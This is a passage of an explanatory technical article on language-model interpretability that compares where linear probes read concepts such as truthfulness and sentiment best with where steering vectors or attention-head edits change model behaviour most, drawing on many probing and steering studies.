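# Why the layer where a concept is easiest to read is often not the layer where changing it works best

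## Reading a concept from a layer and changing it there

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through dozens of layers before it outputs the next word. Researchers can read a concept from a layer, such as whether a statement in the text is true, by training a simple classifier on that layer's activations. They can also try to change the concept by adding a vector to the activations while the model runs, and check whether the output shifts. Both can be done at any layer, but the layer where the classifier is most accurate is often not the layer where adding the vector has the most effect. This matters because researchers commonly use classifier accuracy to decide where to edit a model.

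### What passes between the layers

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and starts with one vector per token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the next steps in terms that later work on steering has taken over. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Each layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Both take the current vector as input, compute something from it and add the result back in. If h(i, ℓ) stands for the vector at token position i after layer ℓ, then

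h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ − 1) + outputs of the layer's heads + output of its MLP

The stream after any layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score (a logit) for each vocabulary token, and these scores set the probabilities for the next token.

Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head computes a weight for each token it can attend to, uses the weights to combine what it extracts from those tokens' vectors, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The heads of a layer work in parallel and independently, each in a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so a head is a much narrower place to read or edit than a whole layer.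 A site is any place where one can read or edit, whether a layer, a head or a token position.

Layers only add to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do this. The stream's vector also keeps the same number of dimensions and the same coordinate system from the first layer to the last, so a researcher can fit a classifier to it, or add a vector to it, in the same way at every layer. But the consequences differ by layer, because in a model with 40 layers, a vector added after layer 10 passes through 30 more layers of computation, while one added after layer 38 passes through two.

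### Reading: probes and the logit lens

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave a model two labelled examples, one true and one false, followed by the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." The prompt ended with "This statement is:" so that the model should continue with TRUE or FALSE. Replacing "Chicago" with "Toronto" makes the statement true and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

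To read truth from the activations, a researcher runs many true and false statements of this kind through the model and stores the vector above the closing full stop at each layer. Then, for each layer separately, the researcher fits a linear probe:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a learned vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the tool under this name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. In their networks, the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. They attributed this to training, which requires the classes to be separable at the last layer. If we chose where to edit such a network by how easily the classes separate, we would always choose the last layer, where the network has almost nothing left to compute.

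The probe must be scored on examples it did not train on. For example, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, fitted each probe on four fifths of their data and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth. With equal numbers of true and false statements, chance accuracy is 50 per cent. Another measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where chance is 0.5. Either measure gives one number per layer, and the layer with the highest number is the probe-best layer. The number also depends on the probe and its training data, as Belinkov (2021) stressed in the survey *Probing Classifiers*. One check is to retrain the probe on randomly assigned labels. If it still scores well, it is memorising examples. Linear probes are less prone to this than more complex ones.

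An even simpler way to find a direction for truth is to take the mean difference, which is the average vector over true statements minus the average over false ones. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that, for positive and negative sentiment in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the mean difference points in almost the same direction as a probe's weights (cosine similarity 0.99). The choice between the two methods matters much more for truth.

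The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final output matrix directly to the vector at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. These are the next tokens the model would be most likely to predict if it stopped at that layer. The method can miss information that the layer holds in some other form.

### Changing: steering, ablation and patching

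Steering adds a multiple of a direction r to the stream:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength. In the example, one would add the truth direction above the full stop of the Chicago sentence and check whether the model moves from FALSE towards TRUE. Ablation removes whatever part of the vector lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · r)r

with r scaled to length one. Both formulas appear in this form in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026). (Some authors use "ablation" for setting a whole component to zero, which is a much blunter operation.)

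A direction can be taken from one layer and applied at another. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), a study of empathy in model outputs, takes one direction from the layer where it is strongest and removes it from the output of every layer at every token, on the grounds that the residual stream is one shared space. Because this ablation changes every layer, it tests the direction but cannot show which layer matters.

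Activation patching works without a direction. It copies a vector from one run of the model into another:

h′(i, ℓ) in the Chicago run = h(i, ℓ) from the Toronto run

*PatchLens* (2026) describes a procedure with three passes: one for each prompt, and a third that reruns the second prompt with the copied activation inserted. Marks and Tegmark did this for every token position and layer in LLaMA-2-13B, each time recording how much the probability of TRUE rose relative to FALSE. Patching changed the answer at three groups of sites: above the city name, above the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt, where the final output matrix already yields tokens such as "true". They think the sites at the end of the statement hold its truth value.

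Patching the sites above the city name changes the answer, but no probe could read the truth of the statement from them, because this kind of model processes text from left to right and has not yet reached the words "in Canada". Those sites encode which city the sentence is about, and the model uses that later to work out whether the statement is true.

Different interventions can also identify different sites as important. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying activations from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it reveals which sites are sufficient to produce it, while copying in the other direction reveals which are necessary to keep it. The results can differ, for instance when two heads do the same job and either is enough. Some models have backup heads that become active only when another head fails, and in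 one study they made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. A site can therefore look unimportant under ablation even though steering it works well.

### The assumption and its appeal

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) examine the assumption that the layer where a probe reads a concept most strongly is also the layer where injecting the concept steers the model most effectively. They regard this assumption as widespread in practice and almost never tested. In its strict form, it predicts that the peak gap, the distance in layers between the probe-best layer and the steering-best layer, is zero. Most users would need only a looser form, in which the two layers may differ as long as steering at the probe-best layer recovers most of the effect available at the steering-best layer (a high recovered share).

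Choosing a layer by probing is appealing mostly because it takes much less computation than testing steering at every layer. The main model of Wang and colleagues has 28 layers, and their probing set has 375 samples. One pass per sample yields the activations of all 28 layers, and fitting a linear classifier to each layer takes little computation. For steering, they used 30 prompts, answers of up to 80 tokens and, in some experiments, six strengths. Testing every layer this way for a single emotion would mean generating 28 × 6 × 30 = 5,040 answers and scoring each with another model. Controls with random directions would double that number.

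In practice, researchers have used reading scores to choose where to intervene, which takes less work than testing interventions directly. Li and colleagues, for instance, ranked attention heads by probe accuracy and intervened on the highest-ranked ones. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) offers some support for this approach. It tests the discriminability index d′, which measures how far apart the activations with and without the concept lie relative to their spread. The score helped to select steering layers for multiple-choice questions and free text, though in free text its success depended on the token position that supplied the training activations. Results from speech models are less encouraging. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) finds that layers with better probes give larger steering benefits in some combinations of model and concept but not in others.

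### Information that is present and information that is used

The best layer for reading a concept can differ from the best layer for changing it because what a probe can read at layer ℓ depends on the layers up to ℓ, while the effect of an edit there also depends on the layers after it. Suppose a model computes by layer 15 that the Chicago sentence is false, and by layer 20 its attention heads have copied that result from the full stop to the end of the prompt. A probe at the full stop may still read the result perfectly at layer 30, since nothing has deleted it. But if no later head reads from that position, editing the result there has no effect on the model's answer.

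The distinction between what a probe can read and what a model uses is older than most work on steering. Belinkov pointed out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a good score doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, by removing every direction from which a linear classifier could recover a grammatical property. Removing coarse part-of-speech information reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90 per cent. Probes could also detect where phrases begin with 85 per cent accuracy (always giving the most common answer scores 59), but removing that information did not harm prediction. Across six properties, a small number, probe accuracy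 was unrelated to how much the model relied on the property. For masked words, part of speech mattered most around layer 3 and again at layer 12, the last, but probes could extract it accurately only towards the end.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) finds the same separation within a single layer. The study used a true/false probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Only two of the 16 features most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both measures flipped the answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped it on 6 per cent, and removing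 random features on 1 per cent. The model still answered True or False every time, so general damage does not explain the flips.

A weak steering effect at the layer where a probe reads a concept best may come from a poor direction rather than a poor layer, which complicates any comparison between layers. Marks and Tegmark trained two kinds of probe on sentences about cities, then added the resulting directions while the model processed false statements about Spanish words. They scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model treats false statements as true with the same confidence it has for true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference direction scored 0.77, although both were added at the same sites and the two probes classified the statements about equally well.

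Sometimes an edit registers at the chosen layer and then fades. *Stories in Space* (2026) steers at layer 9, where probes for all its concepts perform close to their best, but adding the probe direction there alone leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Probes at later layers detected the shift at first but lost it within a few layers. The study attributes this to self-repair, in which later layers undo the edit. Steering over a range of layers carried the shift through to the output.

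## How the two layer curves are measured and compared

The layer where a concept is easiest to read and the layer where it is easiest to change are the peaks of two curves. The first curve plots probe accuracy or AUROC against layer, and the second plots the effect of steering against layer. Several of the choices made in building each curve can move its peak by a few layers or more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built both curves for LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and their procedure is useful to follow step by step.

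### The reading curve

Measuring the reading curve requires labelled texts. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with its reference answers, 5,882 in all, labelled true or false. For sentiment, they used 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative Yelp reviews. They computed directions from half of the texts and scored them on the other half. They kept all answers to a question in the same half, because a probe could otherwise score higher by being tested on questions used to compute it.

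Each text has many tokens, but the probe must give one score per text. Sadeghi and Becker read the vector at the last token. When they scored every token with the same direction and kept the highest score, AUROC fell in all six combinations of model and concept, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. Averaging the vectors over the text and refitting the direction lowered AUROC by at most 0.016 for truthfulness and made no significant difference for sentiment, which is spread over the whole review. Wang and colleagues average over all tokens. Their reading curve for Qwen2.5-Omni measures only how well emotion probes transfer to text from other kinds of input, because they trained the probes on audio or images, tested them on text and averaged the two results. Layer 27 scored best, but a probe trained and tested on text alone might peak at a different layer.

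The next choice is the estimator. The mean difference ignores how widely activations vary within each class, while a good probe gives less weight to dimensions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. Sadeghi and Becker put both into one family of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix, and w is scaled to length one. A smaller λ corrects more strongly for the covariance, while a very large λ leaves w pointing almost exactly along Δμ. λ is given in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. At the layer studied most closely in each model, reading worked best with λ between about τ and 3τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference.

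The lowest of those scores came from Gemma, where the mean difference scored 0.60 on truthfulness at a layer where the best probe reached 0.97. A reading curve based on the mean difference would make that layer appear to contain almost no information about truthfulness. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when classifying five emotions, where chance accuracy is 0.20. Assigning each activation to the nearest class average gave an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.40, but the same method exceeded 0.90 after they rescaled and decorrelated the dimensions.

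### Why the top of the reading curve is flat

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurement at ten depths, from one eighth to seven eighths of the way through each model. From three eighths onward, the AUROC for a given model and concept varied by at most 0.04. For truthfulness in LLaMA, it was 0.958 at layer 12, 0.960 at layer 14 and 0.959 at layer 16. The 95 per cent interval at layer 14 runs from 0.952 to 0.968.

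When the differences are this small, noise can determine which layer scores highest. Their third concept was whether the model could produce a correct answer to a factual question at all. LLaMA's probe-best layer for it was 28, the deepest they tested, with an AUROC of 0.921. Layer 14 reached 0.915, and the two intervals overlap. Choosing the layer with the highest score would therefore move an edit by 14 layers because of a 0.006 difference in AUROC. For sentiment, LLaMA's best layer moved from 14 to 16, by a margin of 0.002, when they chose each layer's direction on one held-out set and scored it on the other.

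*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that was perfectly accurate at every layer of Chameleon-7B. Its curve has no peak, and the paper warns against inferring that all the layers are causally equivalent. Part of the problem is that AUROC cannot exceed 1. Sadeghi and Becker calculate that a probe near this ceiling can lose a third of its discriminability index d′ and still keep about 85 per cent of the amount by which its AUROC exceeds chance.

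One way to handle near-ties is to set a rule in advance. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reads from the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, and chooses its steering layers separately. This rule settles exact ties, but a difference of 0.001 can still determine which layer is chosen. Sadeghi and Becker use a looser rule, keeping every point whose distance from the best one is no larger than the standard error of that distance. They use it to compare directions within a layer, but if applied to layers, it would give a range of layers rather than a single one.

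The rule for choosing the best layer can change the conclusion. In Qwen2.5-Omni, Wang and colleagues report that probing works best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20, a gap of seven layers. But the probe had already reached 95 per cent of its peak accuracy at layer 20, so the gap is zero if it is measured from where the reading curve levels off.

### The steering curve

To measure the steering curve, these studies compute a new direction from the activations at each layer they test. They also have to choose how strongly to steer, and using the same fixed value at every layer makes the comparison misleading.

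The vectors in the residual stream get longer with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41 of GPT2-XL, which compounds to a factor of nearly five. Each layer rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, so the influence of an added vector depends on its length relative to the rest of the stream. An added vector of constant length is therefore almost five times weaker at layer 41 than at layer 5, which would tend to make the steering curve decline with depth even if all layers were equally suitable. However, Heimersheim and Turner also found models in which the vectors get shorter over some layers. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model it tested, but the pattern differs even among models of the same family. *Contrastive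 Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) notes that one fixed strength can be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another.

The usual correction is to scale the push to the activation:

h′ = h + a‖h‖w

where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation and w has length one. With a = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation itself, at any layer. Wang and colleagues and Sadeghi and Becker both steer this way. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, sweeps an ordinary coefficient instead and reports the relative strength alongside it, as the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the stream at that layer. *Sweep Less, Steer More* tries five strengths at every layer and keeps whichever works best on validation data, so each layer competes at its own best setting.

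The best layer for steering can change with the steering strength, even when that strength is well scaled. When Wang and colleagues raised the strength a from 0.08 to 0.12, the best steering layer moved from 18 to 20, and the gap between the reading and steering peaks shrank from nine layers to seven.

Equal relative strength also does not mean equal disruption. In Gemma, a = 0.1 produced a side effect about 100 times too large for a comparison with the other two models, so Sadeghi and Becker used 0.01 there. They define the side effect as

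K = average over neutral sentences of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. K is zero when steering leaves the predictions on neutral text unchanged. They steered at six strengths, measured K on 200 Wikipedia sentences, and read off each direction's steering effect at the strength where K reached a fixed budget. A direction then can't win merely by disturbing the model more.

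This makes directions comparable within a layer. Comparisons between layers are looser because Sadeghi and Becker set a separate budget for each layer, equal to the K that the mean difference causes there at the standard strength. For truthfulness in LLaMA, the budget rises from 0.0004 at layer 4 to 0.0062 at layer 28. Steering truthfulness worked poorly at the late layers even with this larger budget, so they would probably look worse still if every layer had the same budget. For sentiment, the effect persists or grows with depth in two of the three models, and a rising budget could account for some of that growth.

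Raj limits damage differently, by capping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks at 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj applies this cap only when choosing the steering strength, after choosing the layer by its effect on behaviour alone. This method would therefore never consider a layer that steers slightly less but does much less damage.

The choice of which tokens to steer matters as much as the steering strength. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models towards a different rhyme while they wrote the second line of a couplet. Adding the steering vector at the last word of the first line worked in the earlier layers of every model. Adding it one token later, at the line break, worked only in some middle layers of some models. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to move the correct answer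 from option A to option B in the multiple-choice questions it was writing. The effect peaked around layers 10 to 15 at the second-to-last token of the prompt, but was weak at every layer at the last token. Someone who tested only the last token would have found no good steering layer in that model.

Studies also measure different behaviours. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering widens the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, they end a prompt with "Overall, the experience was" and compare the probabilities of eight positive and eight negative words. Both measures detect small shifts, but steering at a layer can change the truthfulness gap on every question without changing any answer. Wang and colleagues let the model write freely and use a separate classifier to score the emotion of the text, which is closer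 to what a user would notice but noisier. The prompt also affects the results. When Sadeghi and Becker removed an instruction from the TruthfulQA prompt and changed one separator, the effect of Gemma's mean difference at the same layer fell from 0.56 to 0.19.

### A weak direction can hide a good layer

Sadeghi and Becker mainly asked which direction in their family reads a concept best and which steers it best. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best range of directions for steering was nearer the mean difference than the best range for reading, though the two ranges partly overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer at all. The result also held at their main layers when they matched the texts used for reading and steering. It is less clear whether an intermediate direction steers even better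 than the mean difference. For sentiment, one did by 27 to 56 per cent, but with matched texts the advantage disappeared in two of the three models.

They explain the weakness of probe directions geometrically. If the model's behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, the effect of pushing in any other direction is the strength of the push multiplied by that direction's cosine with the mean difference. The directions at the probe end of the family had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46. Under the same limit on side effects, they could be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the mean difference, which was not enough to make up for the low cosines. This calculation correctly predicted where along the family steering would peak in all six combinations of model and concept, though it underestimated several of the effects.

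This can distort a comparison of layers. At layer 14 of LLaMA, a direction near the best probe moved the truthfulness margin by 0.07, and the mean difference moved it by 0.33. At layer 18, the mean difference moved it by 0.12. If one study steers layer 14 with a probe direction and another steers layer 18 with the mean difference, layer 18 will look better, although the mean difference is nearly three times as effective at layer 14. *Stories in Space* edited a single layer using probe weights and found no change in behaviour. Self-repair may explain that result, but the choice of direction can't be ruled out as the cause without testing the mean difference at the same layer.

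To compare sites, the steering curve therefore has to use the same type of direction at every site. The reading curve can use a different type. Sadeghi and Becker's layer sweep, for example, reports the best probe of the family for reading and the mean difference for steering. Even when the type is fixed across the steering curve, the choice of type can affect the result. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across the layers of the speech model Whisper was 0.00 when the study steered with class averages and −0.29 when it steered with probe weights, though neither value differs reliably from zero.

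### Peak gap, correlation and recovered share

Researchers can compare the two curves by the gap between their peaks, their correlation across layers, or the recovered share. The correlation shows whether steering also tends to work better at layers where probes work better. The recovered share is the steering effect at a chosen layer divided by the effect at the layer where steering works best, with both effects measured as changes from the unsteered model.

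An invented example with five layers shows how far they can diverge:

| Layer | 10 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| Steering effect | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

Probing works best at layer 26 and steering at layer 18, a peak gap of 8. The correlation between the two curves is −0.34, and steering at layer 26 recovers only 0.02 / 0.40, or 5 per cent, of the available effect. Probing is a poor guide to where to steer by all three measures, but it can still be used to find a good layer. The AUROC values differ by less than 0.01, and choosing the earliest layer within 0.005 of the best AUROC gives layer 14, where steering recovers 0.38 / 0.40, or 95 per cent.

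Wang and colleagues decided before their experiment to count the curves as dissociated if their peaks were at least five layers apart or their correlation was below 0.30. All three of their models met the first criterion (gaps of 7, 10 and 9 layers) but not the second (correlations of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36). Moderate correlations are easy to get because the earliest layers tend to be bad for both reading and steering. For truthfulness in LLaMA, Sadeghi and Becker's figures give a correlation of 0.51 over ten layers, and leaving out layer 4 alone lowers it to 0.33.

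The gap is not always large. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) probed four Qwen3 models for whether a reasoning step was making progress. The layers with the highest AUROC, at roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the depth, matched the best layers for intervention.

The recovered share comes closest to what a user needs to know because it shows how much of the possible gain is lost by choosing the wrong layer. It is unreliable when the possible gain is small. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, steering could raise Llama's accuracy on a 50-question test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) only from 0.86 to 0.88, and the layer chosen by its separation score lowered it to 0.82. This gives a recovered share of −200 per cent. Such cases hardly affect the study's reported results, which are medians over many combinations.

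Sadeghi and Becker do not report peak gaps or recovered shares, but their layer sweep contains the numbers needed to compute them:

| Concept and model | Probe-best layer | Steering-best layer | Peak gap | Recovered at probe-best layer | Earliest layer within 0.005 of best AUROC | Recovered there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 14 | 10 | 4 | 73% | 12 | 94% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 16 | 14 | 2 | 94% | 14 | 100% |
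| Truthfulness, Gemma | 24 | 21 | 3 | 68% | 21 | 100% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 14 | 28 | 14 | 75% | 12 | 40% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 18 | 28 | 10 | 77% | 14 | 43% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 21 | 24 | 3 | 76% | 18 | 53% |

The peak gap is a poor indicator of how much steering effect is lost at the probe-best layer. In LLaMA the gap is 4 layers for truthfulness and 14 for sentiment, yet the probe-best layer recovers about three quarters of the effect for both, because the steering curve for sentiment is nearly flat from layer 16 onward. The rule that helped in the invented example works very well for truthfulness, which steers best in the middle layers or slightly before. For sentiment, the rule picks too early a layer and loses about half of the effect or more. The unequal side-effect budgets may exaggerate that loss, since they could favour the late layers. The sweep also covers only ten layers per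 model.

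## Attention heads chosen by probe accuracy

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 heads, so testing each head separately takes 32 times as many runs as testing each layer, and testing every combination is impossible. Fitting 1,024 probes is still easy, which makes probe accuracy even more attractive for choosing heads than for choosing layers. Li and colleagues used it to choose heads in their inference-time intervention method, which later studies of head steering often extend or use as a baseline.

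### Inference-time intervention

In 2023, Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA-7B could tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the model's own accuracy when it wrote answers. They developed the method to try to close this gap by shifting activations towards truth at the attention heads where the probes were most accurate.

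The researchers ran 5,918 question-answer pairs through the model, each labelled true or false, stored every head's output at the last token, and trained one linear probe per head. For many heads, the probe did no better than chance. The best probe, for the 18th head in layer 14, was 83.3 per cent accurate on held-out data. A single probe trained on all the heads together reached only 84.4 per cent, so one head carried nearly all the information about truth that a linear probe could extract.

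Li and colleagues then ranked the heads by held-out accuracy and steered the top K. In a steered layer, the residual stream becomes

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + Σⱼ Qⱼ(zⱼ + ασⱼθⱼ) + output of the MLP

Here zⱼ is the output of head j, a vector with 128 dimensions, and Qⱼ is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream. The direction θⱼ has length one and points towards truth, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it. For heads outside the top K, the added term is zero. The strength α is measured in standard deviations, so the same value works for heads with large and small activations. The model adds the same vectors at every token it generates, so a developer can store them in its bias terms, and steering then adds almost no computation at run time.

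A search over both settings led to K = 48 and α = 15, though α = 20 worked best in the comparisons below. The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" never says anything false. Li and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to steer, each at its own best strength:

| What they steered | α | True and informative | True | Side effect (KL) |
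|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 0.08 |
| Individual coordinates | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 1.95 |
| Top K heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

For the third row, they used the probe that reads all heads at once and steered the coordinates with the largest weights, matching the number of coordinates in the chosen heads. This produced the most true answers, but only about 71 per cent of answers were informative, compared with 94 per cent for the chosen heads, and the side effect was seven times as large. By steering a few whole heads, they could push strongly on each one and still get useful answers.

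The comparison supports steering few heads, but it does not show that they should be the heads with the most accurate probes. The paper and its appendices include no test of random heads, or of heads with inaccurate probes, at the same K, so any other 48 heads might have done as well. The only random control keeps the chosen heads and replaces the direction with a random one. This lowers the score to 31.2 per cent, about the same as no steering, so the direction matters at these heads. The mean difference also steered better than the probe weights (42.3 against 34.8 per cent), as Marks and Tegmark found for the residual stream.

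### Random heads as a control

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) ran the missing control by steering randomly chosen heads. They steered the 16 heads with the most accurate probes in Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. For the control, they drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed the mean difference at each head, and steered each set over a range of strengths. Steering the probe-chosen heads gave much higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

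The ranking and the steering vectors come from the same activations, so this is weaker evidence for choosing heads by probe accuracy than it looks. At a head where the activations for true and false answers barely differ, the probe scores badly and the mean difference is mostly noise. Steering with that mean difference would fail even if some other vector at the same head worked well.

Wang and Veitch therefore replaced the mean differences with trained edits. The training data were pairs of a true and a false answer to the same question, and training raised the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, up to a limit. In each layer, the edit adds

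⟨a, o⟩ · Wb

to the stream. The vector o contains the outputs of all the layer's heads, W maps head outputs into the stream, and training sets a and b. The entries of b are zero except at the chosen heads, so only those heads write anything new. The product ⟨a, o⟩ sets the strength of the edit separately for each input.

Training edits at the 16 probe-chosen heads worked about as well as training them across all heads, and far better than using mean differences at the same 16. But trained edits also worked about as well at many of the random sets of heads that had failed with mean differences. Wang and Veitch then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen heads, one at a time. Five of these edits matched training across all heads, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

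A likely reason is that training only has to find a vector, within the 128 dimensions a head can write to, that pushes later layers towards true answers. The head itself need not carry any information about truth, so a successful edit there is weak evidence that the concept is located in that head. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), which compared causal tracing with fact editing, adds that such an edit does not show that the site is the best one to edit.

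The test somewhat favors random heads, though, because only b is restricted to the chosen heads. Since a reads the whole layer, an edit that writes through one head can still use information from the other 31. The probe-chosen heads also kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers, not on an answer it writes. The probes were trained on the same kind of text as those fixed answers.

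### Heads chosen by training

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, ran a test closer to ordinary steering, because their trained vectors are constant, like those of inference-time intervention. The first step of their method gives each head a vector A of scaling factors, which multiplies the head's output by 1 + A, one dimension at a time. Training on the task adjusts only these factors, and a penalty keeps most of them small. The method then selects the K heads with the longest vectors A, on the assumption that these heads need the most change. The second step discards the scaling factors and, for each selected head, trains a constant vector to add to its output.

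Because the two steps are separate, Yin and colleagues could run the second step on heads chosen in other ways. They did this for 3 per cent of the heads in three models. On TruthfulQA, the share of questions for which the model gave the correct answer the highest probability was:

| Heads and vectors | Gemma-7B | Llama 2-7B | Llama 2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.5% | 28.4% | 29.1% |
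| Probe-chosen heads, mean difference | 29.7% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Random heads, trained vectors | 55.2% | 46.6% | 54.3% |
| Probe-chosen heads, trained vectors | 56.7% | 57.1% | 56.5% |
| Heads chosen by training, trained vectors | 60.5% | 58.1% | 56.7% |

At the probe-chosen heads, replacing the mean difference with a trained vector added 24 to 27 points. Replacing random heads with probe-chosen ones added 1.5 to 10.5 points. If we treat the heads chosen by training as the best available, the recovered share is 87 to 99 per cent for probe-chosen heads and 61 to 91 per cent for random heads. Probing found good heads for this concept, but random heads were often nearly as good once the vectors were trained.

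The advantage did not hold for every task. Yin and colleagues also tested the models on MQuAKE, where they have to reason from a counterfactual premise, and CLUTRR, where they infer family relationships from a short story. Probe-chosen heads did better than random ones on MQuAKE in all three models, but on CLUTRR they were 1.2 to 3.1 points worse in all three. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, accuracy was 69.4 per cent with random heads, 71.9 with probe-chosen heads and 73.4 with heads chosen by training.

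Choosing whole layers by probe accuracy worked worse than choosing heads at random. When Yin and colleagues took the K heads from the layers with the best probes, the average fell to 67.2 per cent. TruthfulQA accuracy in Llama 2-13B was only 31.5 per cent, barely above that of the unsteered model, even though the vectors were trained the same way. Concentrating the edits in one or two layers may work poorly whichever layers are chosen.

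These results suggest that the choice of heads matters. Heads selected for one task also tended to work worse on another. On TruthfulQA, using heads selected for a different task lowered scores by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B those heads could do worse than random ones. These results disagree with Wang and Veitch less than they appear to, because all the TruthfulQA figures in the table are multiple-choice scores, and Wang and Veitch also found a small advantage for probe-chosen heads on multiple-choice scores. The clearest evidence that random heads are just as good comes from written answers and from edits whose strength could vary with the input.

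### Heads ranked by their effect on the output

Training at every candidate head takes a lot of compute. Estimating how much each head affects the output takes less, and can replace probing as a way to choose heads. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared ranking heads by probe accuracy with ranking them by their effect on the output. Their probes detected whether Python code written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contained one of five kinds of security vulnerability. For each kind, they set the outputs of the 256 heads with the most accurate probes to zero, one head at a time, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for a safe piece of code over a vulnerable one.

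Within those 256 heads, a head's rank by probe accuracy had almost no relation to its measured effect. The rank correlation was between −0.07 and 0.02 for all five vulnerabilities. The most influential head never ranked higher than about 64th by probe accuracy, so steering only the top 48 heads would have missed it for every vulnerability.

Yan and Yao then steered with the mean difference at the highest-ranked heads of each list. Each cell in the table gives the share of programs with the vulnerability, followed by the share that worked correctly:

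| Vulnerability | No steering | Heads ranked by probe | Heads ranked by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
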